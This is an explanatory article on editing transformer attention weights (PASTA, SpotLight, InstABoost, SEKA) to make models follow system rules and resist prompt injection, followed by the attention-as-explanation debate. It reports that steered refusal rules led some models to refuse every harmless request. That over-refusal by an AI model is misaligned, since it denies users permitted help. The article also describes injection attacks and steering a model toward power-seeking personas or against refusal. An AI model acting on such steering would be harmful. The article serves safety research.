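# Can editing attention weights be trusted to fix unsafe behavior in language models?

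## What attention weights are and how they can be edited

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Inside a transformer, attention weights set how much each piece of text draws on every earlier piece. The model computes these weights for each input, and anyone with access to its internals can change them while it runs, without retraining. Researchers have tried this to make models keep to their instructions, ignore commands planted in web pages, flatter users less and describe images more accurately. They disagree about whether such edits are a principled and reliable way to correct unsafe behavior, and much of the disagreement stems from how attention works.

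### From text to the next token

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Each position in the text has a running state, called the residual stream, which every layer updates by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the new state as the sum of the old state, the output of attention, and the output of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, while attention carries information between positions.

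After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. A safety rule at the top of the prompt and a malicious line in an email can therefore affect the next token only if attention carries their information to the final position, either directly or through positions in between.

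### Heads, queries, keys and values

The attention part of a layer consists of many heads that run in parallel. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 64 heads in each of 80 layers. For every position, a head derives three vectors from the running state by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The query represents what the current position needs. The key represents what a position has to offer, in a form that the head can compare with a query. The value holds the content that the head will carry over if the match is good. With q for the current query, K for all the keys stacked together and V for all the values, the head computes:

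a = softmax(qKᵀ/√d)

head output = aV

The expression inside the brackets gives one attention logit per token, a raw matching score. Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products tend to grow with d, and very large logits put the softmax in a range where training makes little progress. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights a lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors.

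The layer then combines the outputs of its heads. Vaswani and colleagues described this as joining the outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding all the results to the running state. The second description is more convenient for interventions because it lets researchers change one head's contribution without changing the others in the layer. Elhage and colleagues also observed that queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately determine what content it moves. An edit to attention weights changes only which tokens are drawn on, at least within the head where it happens.

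### A three-token example

If a head attends to three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the last logit raises its exponential to about 2.72 and the total to about 12.83, so the weights become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

The first two logits did not change, but both tokens lost about 13% of their attention weight. Increasing one token's weight reduces the others in proportion to their size, so the largest of them loses the most. Here, the third token gained 0.12, of which 0.09 came from the first token.

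The edit's effect on the output also depends on the values. If the three tokens' values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 10 rather than vectors, the edit raises the head's output from 2.05 to 3.12. Before the edit, the third token received less than a tenth of the attention but supplied 0.90 of the 2.05. This kind of mismatch is one reason attention weights may fail to explain outputs.

In real models, the token with the largest attention weight often has almost no content. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that receives much attention but contributes little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that in Llama and other common models the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A widely discussed explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant,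 so the spare weight goes to the sink.

An edit can therefore take a large amount of attention from the sink. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) measured this effect in Ultravox, a model that takes audio as well as text. Six people spoke in turn in a recording, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Das added a bias to the logits of the chosen speaker's tokens in 100 heads and subtracted the same amount for the other five speakers. At a bias of 5, the model described the chosen speaker on 98.7% of trials. At a bias of 2, 82% of the extra attention came from the other speakers. At 5, only 17% came from them, while 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the sink. As Das writes, a bias "does not create attention; it moves it", so an edit can reduce attention to tokens it was not meant to affect.

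### The kinds of edit

An attention-weight intervention is any change to attention logits or weights while the model runs, with the trained parameters left as they are. Attention steering is the common case of raising or lowering attention to a chosen span of text or image. Applied to the example, the basic edits give these weights:

| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
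| Add 1 to the third logit | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Double the third weight, then renormalize | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Raise the softmax temperature to 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Lower the softmax temperature to 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Block the first token | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

(Rounding makes two of the rows sum to 1.01.)

Adding a constant c to a token's logit multiplies its exponential by eᶜ, so the effect grows fast. A bias of 5 on the third token would raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.94. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds the same constant to the logit of every instruction token in all heads and layers. Some methods cap the bias so that it doesn't drown out the other tokens. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) does this when drawing a driving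 model's attention to other road users.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that multiplying an attention weight by m and renormalizing is equivalent to adding log m to its logit, so doubling a weight equals adding a bias of about 0.69. Raising the logits of a span is also equivalent to lowering all logits outside it by the same amount, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

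Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the weights and values below 1 sharpen them. Because the ranking of the tokens stays the same, temperature is poorly suited to favoring a particular instruction, but it is a reasonable way to adjust a head whose attention is too scattered or too concentrated.

Blocking a token means adding minus infinity to its logit, which makes the logit's exponential zero. Transformers already block every later token this way, so that predictions don't depend on later text. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, block text from untrusted sources partially, using a gate between 0 and 1 for each head to scale attention to that text. Training sets the gates, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

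These edits usually slow the model down because they prevent it from using fast attention software, which saves time by never writing out the full table of weights. Zeng and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 2.4 times.

### What is not an attention edit

Several other methods also change a model's behavior from the inside, and papers often compare them with attention steering.

Rescaling a head's output multiplies the weighted average aV by a number after the head computes it. In the example, halving the output reduces it from 2.05 to about 1.03. This halves the contributions of all three tokens but doesn't change the attention weights. Setting the output to zero is one form of head ablation, which researchers use to find out what a head does.

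Zeng and colleagues rescale the value vectors of chosen tokens instead. Doubling the third token's value in the example would add 0.90 to the output and leave the other two contributions unchanged, whereas an attention edit would have shrunk them. They consider this an advantage because the edit changes only the chosen token's contribution.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's running state to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The method in *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) derives its vector by running an audio model on the same recording under two different instructions and contrasting the internal states. It then adds the vector at each step of generation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a famous case in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden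 Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The researchers did not edit attention weights directly. However, later layers compute their queries and keys from the altered state, so activation steering can shift attention as a side effect, and *Steering Where to Listen* reports such a shift.

Retraining, including the lighter form called fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist in every later use. An attention edit lasts only until the operator switches it off.

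### Attacks and how to count them

Attention edits target both accidental failures, such as a model losing track of an instruction in a long conversation, and failures caused by an attacker. One such attack is a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on its output. Typically, the user writes an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

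A prompt injection usually comes from someone other than the user. The attacker puts instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats them as the user's commands. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when a user types the injection in.) This can happen because applications combine the developer's rules, the user's request and the downloaded page into one sequence of tokens, and an attention head can draw on any part of it.

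Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants, so a lower rate is safer. It depends on both the model and the attacks used. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, a fixed collection of injected commands succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with no added defense. The team then trained another language model to write injections against it, and the rate rose to 95%.

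### Four questions for judging a fix

Assessing an attention edit starts with checking whether it reduces some bad behavior. How far to trust the edit also depends on four other things.

1. Does it work on new inputs? Researchers choose which heads to edit, and how hard, by looking at examples, and the choice may fit quirks of those examples. Das selected heads on the first 50 recordings and ran the main tests on recordings kept apart from them. New wording, new languages and new tasks are harder tests again.

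2. Does it leave other behavior alone? The name for this is specificity. Since attention to one span comes out of the rest, Guardieiro and colleagues expect too strong a boost to an instruction to starve the model of details in the user's question that it needs for a relevant answer.

3. Does it hold when someone tries to defeat it? The relevant test is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker develops with knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. The jump from 0% to 95% is a fair warning about results that rest on fixed attacks alone.

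4. Does anyone know why it works? An edit can succeed by a route its designers did not intend. Das's steering might work because the chosen speaker gained attention or because the sink lost it, and Das names the experiment that would help to tell (bias the sink alone) as one still to do. Without an answer, it is hard to predict when the effect will fail.

Researchers hold three views on how attention edits fare against these questions. Guardieiro and colleagues represent the view that editing attention is a sound approach, because attention controls how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output, so an operator can strengthen an instruction directly. Critics reply that such edits treat a symptom, and they can point to work such as *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026), which shows that a token's influence also depends on the size and direction of its value vector.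 A third, narrower view, close to the one Shilov and colleagues take of prompt injection, is that attention edits are sound only for routing failures, where the model already has the ability it needs but draws on the wrong text.

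## The case that steering attention is a sound way to control behavior

Attention is divided among all the tokens in a prompt, so a system prompt rule's share shrinks as the prompt grows. If a 20-token rule sits in a 100-token prompt and a head scores all the tokens equally, the rule gets 20% of the weight. Adding a document that brings the prompt to 2,000 tokens cuts that share to 1%, even if the document doesn't contradict the rule.

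The case for attention steering starts with the idea that if an instruction fails because the rest of the prompt outweighs it, the direct remedy is to change the attention weights. An operator can do this for any span of text, at any strength, and can use a formula to calculate the immediate effect on the weights. No such formula exists for the effect of putting the instruction in capital letters.

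### Why instructions lose

Zeng and colleagues examined the model's attention during one such failure. The system prompt asked for English, the user asked for French, and the model began its reply in French. Attention from the final position fell mainly on the user's request, especially in the later layers. In their wider tests of conflicting instructions, Llama and Qwen models followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time. Adding "You must always follow this constraint." to the system prompt raised this to at most 32%, and the user's text still had more influence, through almost the same heads as before.

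Models can also become worse at following instructions over a conversation when nothing conflicts with those instructions. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) gave models five standing instructions at the start of a five-turn conversation and found that accuracy fell by 18.2% on average over the five turns. In a related test, repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop from about 20% to about 5%. This fits the arithmetic of attention, since repetition gives the instructions more tokens, but it also moves them closer to the latest question, which may also help.

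Formatting is an unreliable substitute for steering attention. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), putting asterisks around an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, lowered LLaMA-7B's rate of valid answers from 60% to 19%. Newer models cope better with such marks. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), double asterisks raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at naming people's occupations from 85% to 91%.

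None of this proves that a lack of attention caused the failures. Moving attention weight back to the instruction is a better test, because if the model then follows the instruction again, the lack of attention played at least some part in the failures.

### Three rules for moving the weight

General-purpose attention steering of language models largely goes back to PASTA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They wanted a counterpart to bold type, so PASTA lets the user mark a span of text and makes the model draw on it more. In a chosen set of heads, it multiplies the weight of every token outside the span by a small number α and then renormalizes. They set α to 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying the weights inside the span by 100 before renormalizing, or adding about 4.6 to their logits.

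SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor, measures the share of attention that the span already receives. If the share is below a target, SpotLight adds log(target/share) to the logit of each token in the span. Otherwise, it does nothing. SpotLight calculates the bias separately for each head and position, so the bias changes as the model generates text.

InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, applies a constant bias B to every instruction token. They usually express the bias's strength as the multiplier e^B, and tried multipliers from 1 to 20.

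Suppose a head attends to ten tokens with equal logits, and three of the ten are the instruction. The instruction starts with 0.30 of the attention. The three rules then give:

PASTA with α = 0.01: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70) ≈ 0.98

InstABoost with multiplier 5: (5 × 0.30) / (5 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 0.68

SpotLight with target 0.5: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.42

SpotLight usually gives the span less attention than its target. In the example, its bias raises the span's weight from 0.30 to 0.5, but the other weights stay at 0.70, so the total is 1.20 and renormalizing brings the span down to about 0.42. Reaching 0.5 would take a multiplier of 2.33 rather than SpotLight's 1.67. Guardieiro and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the rule as guaranteeing a minimum share. In an appendix, Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the new share as target / (1 + target − old share), which never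 exceeds the target. The gap hardly matters at the target of 0.1 used in their main experiments, where the new share is always at least 0.091.

A more important difference appears when heads start from different places:

| Instruction's share before the edit | PASTA, α = 0.01 | InstABoost, multiplier 5 | SpotLight, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
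| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

InstABoost barely affects a head that had almost no attention on the instruction. SpotLight changes such a head the most, multiplying the instruction's weight by 50 before renormalizing, and leaves alone any head that already meets the target. At this setting, PASTA makes the instruction far outweigh everything else in most heads, so the choice of which heads to edit matters a great deal.

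### Which heads to steer

Zhang and colleagues found that applying PASTA to all of LLaMA-7B's heads made the model worse at the JSON task than it was without steering. They therefore choose which heads to steer by first testing each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks. They rank the heads for each task and keep those near the top of every ranking. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks takes about four million runs. Steering between 50 and 100 heads gave the best results.

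Profiling only has to be done once if the chosen heads also work for new tasks. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, they mostly did. PASTA's average score was 95 with heads chosen on all four tasks, and 86 with heads chosen on three tasks and tested on the fourth. Both scores were higher than the 73 the model reached with three worked examples in its prompt.

Venkateswaran and Contractor came to the opposite conclusion about heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a single layer often made the model worse at following instructions, while steering every head in every layer gave the best results. The two findings are less contradictory than they look. PASTA multiplies the relative weight of the instruction by 100, and SpotLight at a target of 0.1 asks for a tenth of the attention. A hard push on every head deprives the model of the rest of its input, and a light one need not. Guardieiro and colleagues make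 a similar argument for doing without head selection: a modest constant bias changes little in heads where the instruction had a negligible share to begin with. (The learned gates of Shilov and colleagues leave the choice to training instead.)

### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works. It builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that some of them helped develop, which treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules. In this framework, the model holds a set of facts that are currently true. Attention selects the rules whose conditions hold, and the layer adds their consequences to the set. Some rules come from the instruction, and the rest come from the user's text and the output so far.

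Say that m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step. Without an edit, each has a weight of 1/(m + k). With a bias of B on the instruction rules, the weights become:

each instruction rule: e^B / (m·e^B + k)

each competing rule: 1 / (m·e^B + k)

Hostile text can now override the instruction only by pushing harder than before. To erase a fact that should stay true, or to plant one that should stay false, it needs a push that is larger by a factor of:

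(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

This factor lies between 1 and e^B. If the ten tokens in the earlier example were rules, three from the instruction and seven from elsewhere, a multiplier of 5 would make the instruction (15 + 7)/10 = 2.2 times as hard to override. The factor approaches 5 only when most of the rules that apply come from the instruction.

The same formula accounts for the side effects. Each rule adds its weight times a fixed scale to the total for the fact it implies. A new fact becomes true if its total reaches 2/3 and stays false if the total is 1/3 or less. With a scale of 10, one competing rule contributes 10/10 = 1 before any boost, enough to establish its fact. At a multiplier of 5 it contributes 10/22, or about 0.45, and the outcome is uncertain. At a multiplier of 10 it contributes 10/37, or about 0.27, and the fact stays false. If that rule carried a detail of the user's question,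 the model will follow the instruction but miss the question. The theory therefore supports a moderate boost rather than the largest possible one.

The theory's proofs assume that all applicable rules have the same logit and that every other rule scores lower by a margin greater than B. The theory also treats facts as either true or false, and rules as having the form "if these facts hold, then add those". A request to be tactful doesn't fit this form neatly, and Guardieiro and colleagues say that the theory needs extending to more general instructions. Under the theory, boosting an instruction also can't help if the language model doesn't recognize that the instruction's condition is met, because the rule never becomes applicable.

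The guarantee is weakest in long responses, where it is most needed. Every step of output adds at least one competing rule. After 500 steps, a multiplier of 5 makes three instruction rules only about 1.02 times as hard to override as they would be without the multiplier. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge this dilution in their appendix. They also show that a third kind of attack, which cancels the consequence of an instruction rule, has a different bound, which becomes fragile when many competing rules apply.

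In tests on a small transformer trained to solve logic problems, raising the bias to 2.5 forced an attacker to repeat the hostile text more times to make the model forget facts or suppress rules. Accuracy on clean problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. These results are good support for the theory in the kind of model it describes. For a chatbot, the theory is closer to an analogy, but it can still be tested. Obedience should rise with the boost, and the relevance of the answers should eventually fall.

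### What steering improves

PASTA's evaluation covered four tasks: answering in JSON, replacing gendered pronouns, naming a person's occupation from a biography, and answering from a new fact that contradicts an old one. LLaMA-7B's average score was 67 with a plain prompt and 95 with PASTA. The effect was clearest on the new-fact task, where the prompt stated both what used to be true and what was true now. The model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one 58.5% of the time without steering and 99.6% with it.

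PASTA also made the wording of instructions matter less. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, another early open model, three versions of the same instructions. Across the versions, the average score ranged from 39 to 67 with plain prompting and from 76 to 87 with PASTA. This is among the better arguments for steering attention, because a safety rule should work however it is phrased.

However, PASTA could improve a model's formatting while making its answers less accurate. On the JSON task, it raised GPT-J's rate of valid output from 29% to 92% but lowered the share of answers giving the biography subject's correct occupation from 25% to 19%.

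Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (such as a minimum word count), Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every instruction in 51% of prompts with SpotLight and 42% without it. Qwen2.5 72B improved from 49% to 55%, so a large model benefited too. In the five-turn conversations, SpotLight cut the average loss of accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%.

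It also raised scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages, by about 10% on average. However, the experimenters used the dataset's labels to highlight the two supporting facts, which a user could do only by already knowing where the answer was. SpotLight did not help models follow instructions to be helpful or supportive, and Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that following these depends more on the model's abilities than on how much it attends to the request.

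The refusal tests of SpotLight are the closest of these experiments to a safety application. The system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to answer questions about them with "I cannot answer". The tests used 2,000 harmful requests from a public collection and 210 harmless ones that resembled them. On average, SpotLight raised refusals of harmful requests by 6.2% and use of the exact prescribed words by 9.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, use of the exact words rose by 28.3%. The models also answered slightly more of the harmless requests on average, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer.

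With PASTA's fixed bias, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all of the harmless requests. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's target, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. It seems that boosting a rule about refusing can make a model more likely to refuse in general. The harmful requests were also a fixed set, so the test doesn't show how well SpotLight would work against someone trying to defeat it.

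Zeng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, independently tested PASTA's reweighting on direct conflicts between a system prompt and a user. They chose their own heads and found a large effect, with obedience to the system prompt rising from below 18% to between 58% and 79%. Their own method, which rescales value vectors instead, reached 70% to 92% and did better in every setting. The results support the idea that the balance between spans matters, but give less support to the idea that attention weights are the best place to adjust it.

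### InstABoost on 15 tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing InstABoost against plain prompting, PASTA, SpotLight and five forms of activation steering on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average success rate in percent for 13 of the tasks. For activation steering, it uses the form with the best average for each type of task.

| Type of task | No instruction | Instruction only | Activation steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
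|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion (6 tasks) | 4 | 69 | 53 | 82 | 93 | 88 |
| Acting as a power- or wealth-seeking AI (4) | 16 | 86 | 59 | 89 | 79 | 93 |
| Answering questions correctly (2) | 59 | 63 | 59 | 56 | 58 | 63 |
| Making text less toxic (1) | 5 | 64 | 48 | 58 | 58 | 62 |

The other two tasks concerned refusals, and they point to a general risk. Boosting strengthens whichever instruction the operator selects, including one that works against refusal, so it does not by itself make a model safe.

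InstABoost helped most where the plain instruction left room for improvement. It raised success at expressing fear from 50% to 92%, and joy from 38% to 66%. It made no difference for surprise and disgust, where prompting alone already succeeded at least 98% of the time. It tied with prompting on question answering, and the two-point difference on toxicity is well within the margin of error of about ten points.

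Just writing the instruction worked as well as boosting attention to it for reducing toxic text and making answers more truthful, which are the results an operator would want from a safety tool. The clear gains came from making a model sound afraid or act greedy. Those gains show that steering attention is an effective way to control a model, but they are indirect evidence that it makes a model safer.

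Guardieiro and colleagues stress that InstABoost never did worse than the plain instruction, within error. Some of that reliability comes from how they tuned it. They used separate validation examples to pick the multiplier from a range that began at 1, which means no boost. PASTA had a fixed strength and a fixed set of heads, so tuning couldn't turn it off. A practitioner with validation examples for each task could tune InstABoost the same way, but someone who sets one multiplier for every instruction shouldn't count on it being as reliable.

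### What too much steering does

Activation steering and attention steering fail in different ways. Guardieiro and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the question. Fluency fell sharply as they increased the strength of activation steering. One variant adds the average difference between the model's internal states for two sets of examples. At a strength of 0.4, it produced a readable answer about art in a sad voice, but at 0.6 it repeated phrases about loss and grief and scored 0 for fluency. The researchers suggest that adding a vector can push the model into internal states unlike any that occurred in training, whereas reweighting attention only changes the mix of information already there.

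With SpotLight at a target of 0.4, the model wrote well-formed sentences but didn't answer the question. When asked how it defined art, it wrote only about its own deep sadness and scored 0 for relevance. With InstABoost, the model still answered the question at a multiplier of 19. However, InstABoost's average fluency on the sadness task was 1.48, compared with 1.82 for the plain instruction.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain SpotLight's failure with a proof that a high target leaves too little attention for the user's text. The proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target, but by Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula it generally doesn't. The behavior of individual heads may be a better explanation. At a target of 0.4, SpotLight raises a head that gave the instruction 1% of its attention to 29%, while InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 would raise it to 16%.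 If such heads carry the information about the user's question, SpotLight disrupts them the most. Edits that are too strong also damage models that read images.

### Steering without the slowdown

All three methods need the full table of attention weights, which has about 19 million cells per head for a prompt of 4,362 tokens. Fast attention software avoids writing out this table. FlashAttention, the best-known example, computes attention in small tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it gives exact results and runs two to three times as fast as standard code, because moving data to and from the main memory is the usual bottleneck.

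Li and colleagues measured the added time and memory on prompts of that average length with Qwen3-8B. PASTA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, and for batches of ten it raised peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes. SpotLight's designers measured a smaller increase in time for their method, between 3% and 33% depending on the model and dataset, though their runs with and without SpotLight both lacked the usual optimizations.

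Their alternative, SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), edits the keys before attention begins. Changing a token's key changes how much attention it receives, and FlashAttention can then run as normal. The edit to the key k of each highlighted token is, in its simplest form:

k′ = k + gPk

Here P is a matrix that picks out the part of the key lying along certain directions, and g sets the strength. The edit multiplies that part by 1 + g and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. SEKA's full version combines two such edits.

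To find the directions, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of short invented contexts with a question for each. One context described a portfolio manager who allocates capital. They recorded the keys for "capital" with no question, with a question about what the manager allocates, and with a question about a climate model. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to identify the directions most strongly associated with relevance. SEKA steers only the heads where the keys differ enough between the relevant and irrelevant questions, mostly in the middle and later layers.

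The resulting change in the logit depends on the query, unlike the constant change in InstABoost. Suppose the key is (3, 1), the relevance direction lies along the first axis and g = 0.5, so the edited key is (4.5, 1). The key's dot product with a query of (1, 2) rises from 5 to 6.5, but with a query of (−1, 2) it falls from −1 to −2.5. Highlighting a token can therefore reduce the attention it gets from some positions, which makes SEKA subtler than a plain boost and harder to predict.

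| Method | What it edits | Heads | Preparation | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Attention weights | Selected | Trial runs for every head | No |
| SpotLight | Attention logits | All | Choose a target | No |
| InstABoost | Attention logits | All | Choose a multiplier | No |
| SEKA | Keys | Selected | Learn directions, tune strength | Yes |

SEKA added only 0.03 seconds per prompt, and its accuracy was competitive with PASTA's. On the new-fact task, Qwen3-8B preferred the new fact 39% of the time without steering, 93% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. On the occupation task, the corresponding scores were 76%, 86% and 89%. PASTA did slightly better than SEKA on pronouns, where the model already scored 98% without steering.

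In a control experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones but steered the same heads. Qwen3-4B still preferred the new fact 95% of the time, compared with 99% with the learned directions and 45% with no steering. Much of the benefit in that case evidently came from amplifying the keys in suitable heads, whatever the direction. The learned directions mattered far more on Gemma3-12B, which preferred the new fact 63% of the time with random directions and 99% with learned ones. Using random directions without selecting heads lowered Qwen3-4B's score on one task, changing every pronoun, to 37%, from 91% with no steering.

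Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, refined the method by learning directions from the difference between the relevant and irrelevant conditions, which removes whatever the two have in common. Their methods matched or beat the best earlier method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the margins were small, since SEKA was already near the ceiling on several tasks. One of their two versions also edits the values, on the grounds that drawing more attention to a token doesn't strengthen the content it supplies. This version helped on some tasks and lowered scores on others.

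All of these methods require someone to say which text matters. Li and colleagues illustrated this with lists of 30 passages, only one of which held the answer to a question. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of such a list. Using SEKA to highlight passages around the middle made models do well on answers there, but highlighting all 30 sometimes made the original problem slightly worse. Identifying the right text is fairly easy for a safety rule, because the developer wrote the system prompt and knows where it is. It is much harder when the important text is somewhere in a user's documents.

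## The objection that attention weights do not explain what a model does

Critics of attention steering argue that attention weights don't show why a model produced its output. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule, and a heatmap (a display that colors each token by its weight) shows that the rule received only 1% of the attention. An observer might conclude that the low share caused the failure and that raising it would prevent another. The critics argue that editing the weights leaves the underlying cause in place, so it can produce the same failure in another way.

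The objection is that attention weights do not explain what a model does, so editing them cannot be trusted to control its behavior. The evidence for the premise is fairly strong, although the best-known evidence comes from models quite unlike today's. The conclusion is much less secure, because changing a weight can be an effective way to change behavior even if the weight explains that behavior poorly.

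### The experiments behind the objection

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They tested this mostly on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which process text word by word. Their networks processed each text in both directions and produced a vector, called a hidden state, for every word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction. The tasks included judging movie reviews, sorting news stories, spotting diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about short passages.

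For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared the result with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how much the prediction moves when a word's input changes very slightly. The other deleted each word in turn and recorded the change. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

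| Texts | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, chronic anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

In the recurrent networks, attention's agreement with gradients and deletion was modest at best. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other, by more than 0.2 on average, so random noise in the rankings is not a convincing explanation. The last column comes from a simpler network in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Agreement was much higher there, which suggests that the disagreement arises when a recurrent network mixes words together before attention is applied.

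For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained model's attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random among the words often changed the prediction little, even in texts where a few words had held a lot of weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum.

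For one negative movie review, the original attention weights emphasized "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 with weights that emphasized "was" instead. Someone who saw only a heatmap of the original weights would have concluded that "waste" determined the prediction. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

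Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a more lenient test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They checked only whether the weights ranked the hidden states correctly by importance, not how the hidden states relate to the original words. In some of their models, the last attention layer took a weighted average of sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again, which amounts to blocking a token. The model's decision changed in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it in roughly 2% to 5%. The weights therefore carried information about importance, but less than a heatmap with one bright sentence would suggest. Redundancy partly explains why so few decisions changed, since a question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal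 the topic.

They also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradient (here, how much the decision moves for a small change in each attention weight) usually took fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better.

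### Why different weights can give the same output

A head's output is a weighted average of values, and many sets of weights can give the same average. This happens most obviously when values are similar or cancel out. Take three tokens whose values are single numbers:

| Values | First set of weights | Second set of weights | Output with either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 3.7 |
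| 3, −3, 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0 |

In the first row, two tokens have the same value, so moving most of the weight from one to the other changes the heatmap greatly but does not change the output. In the second row, the first two tokens cancel each other out whether they hold 90% of the weight or 10%.

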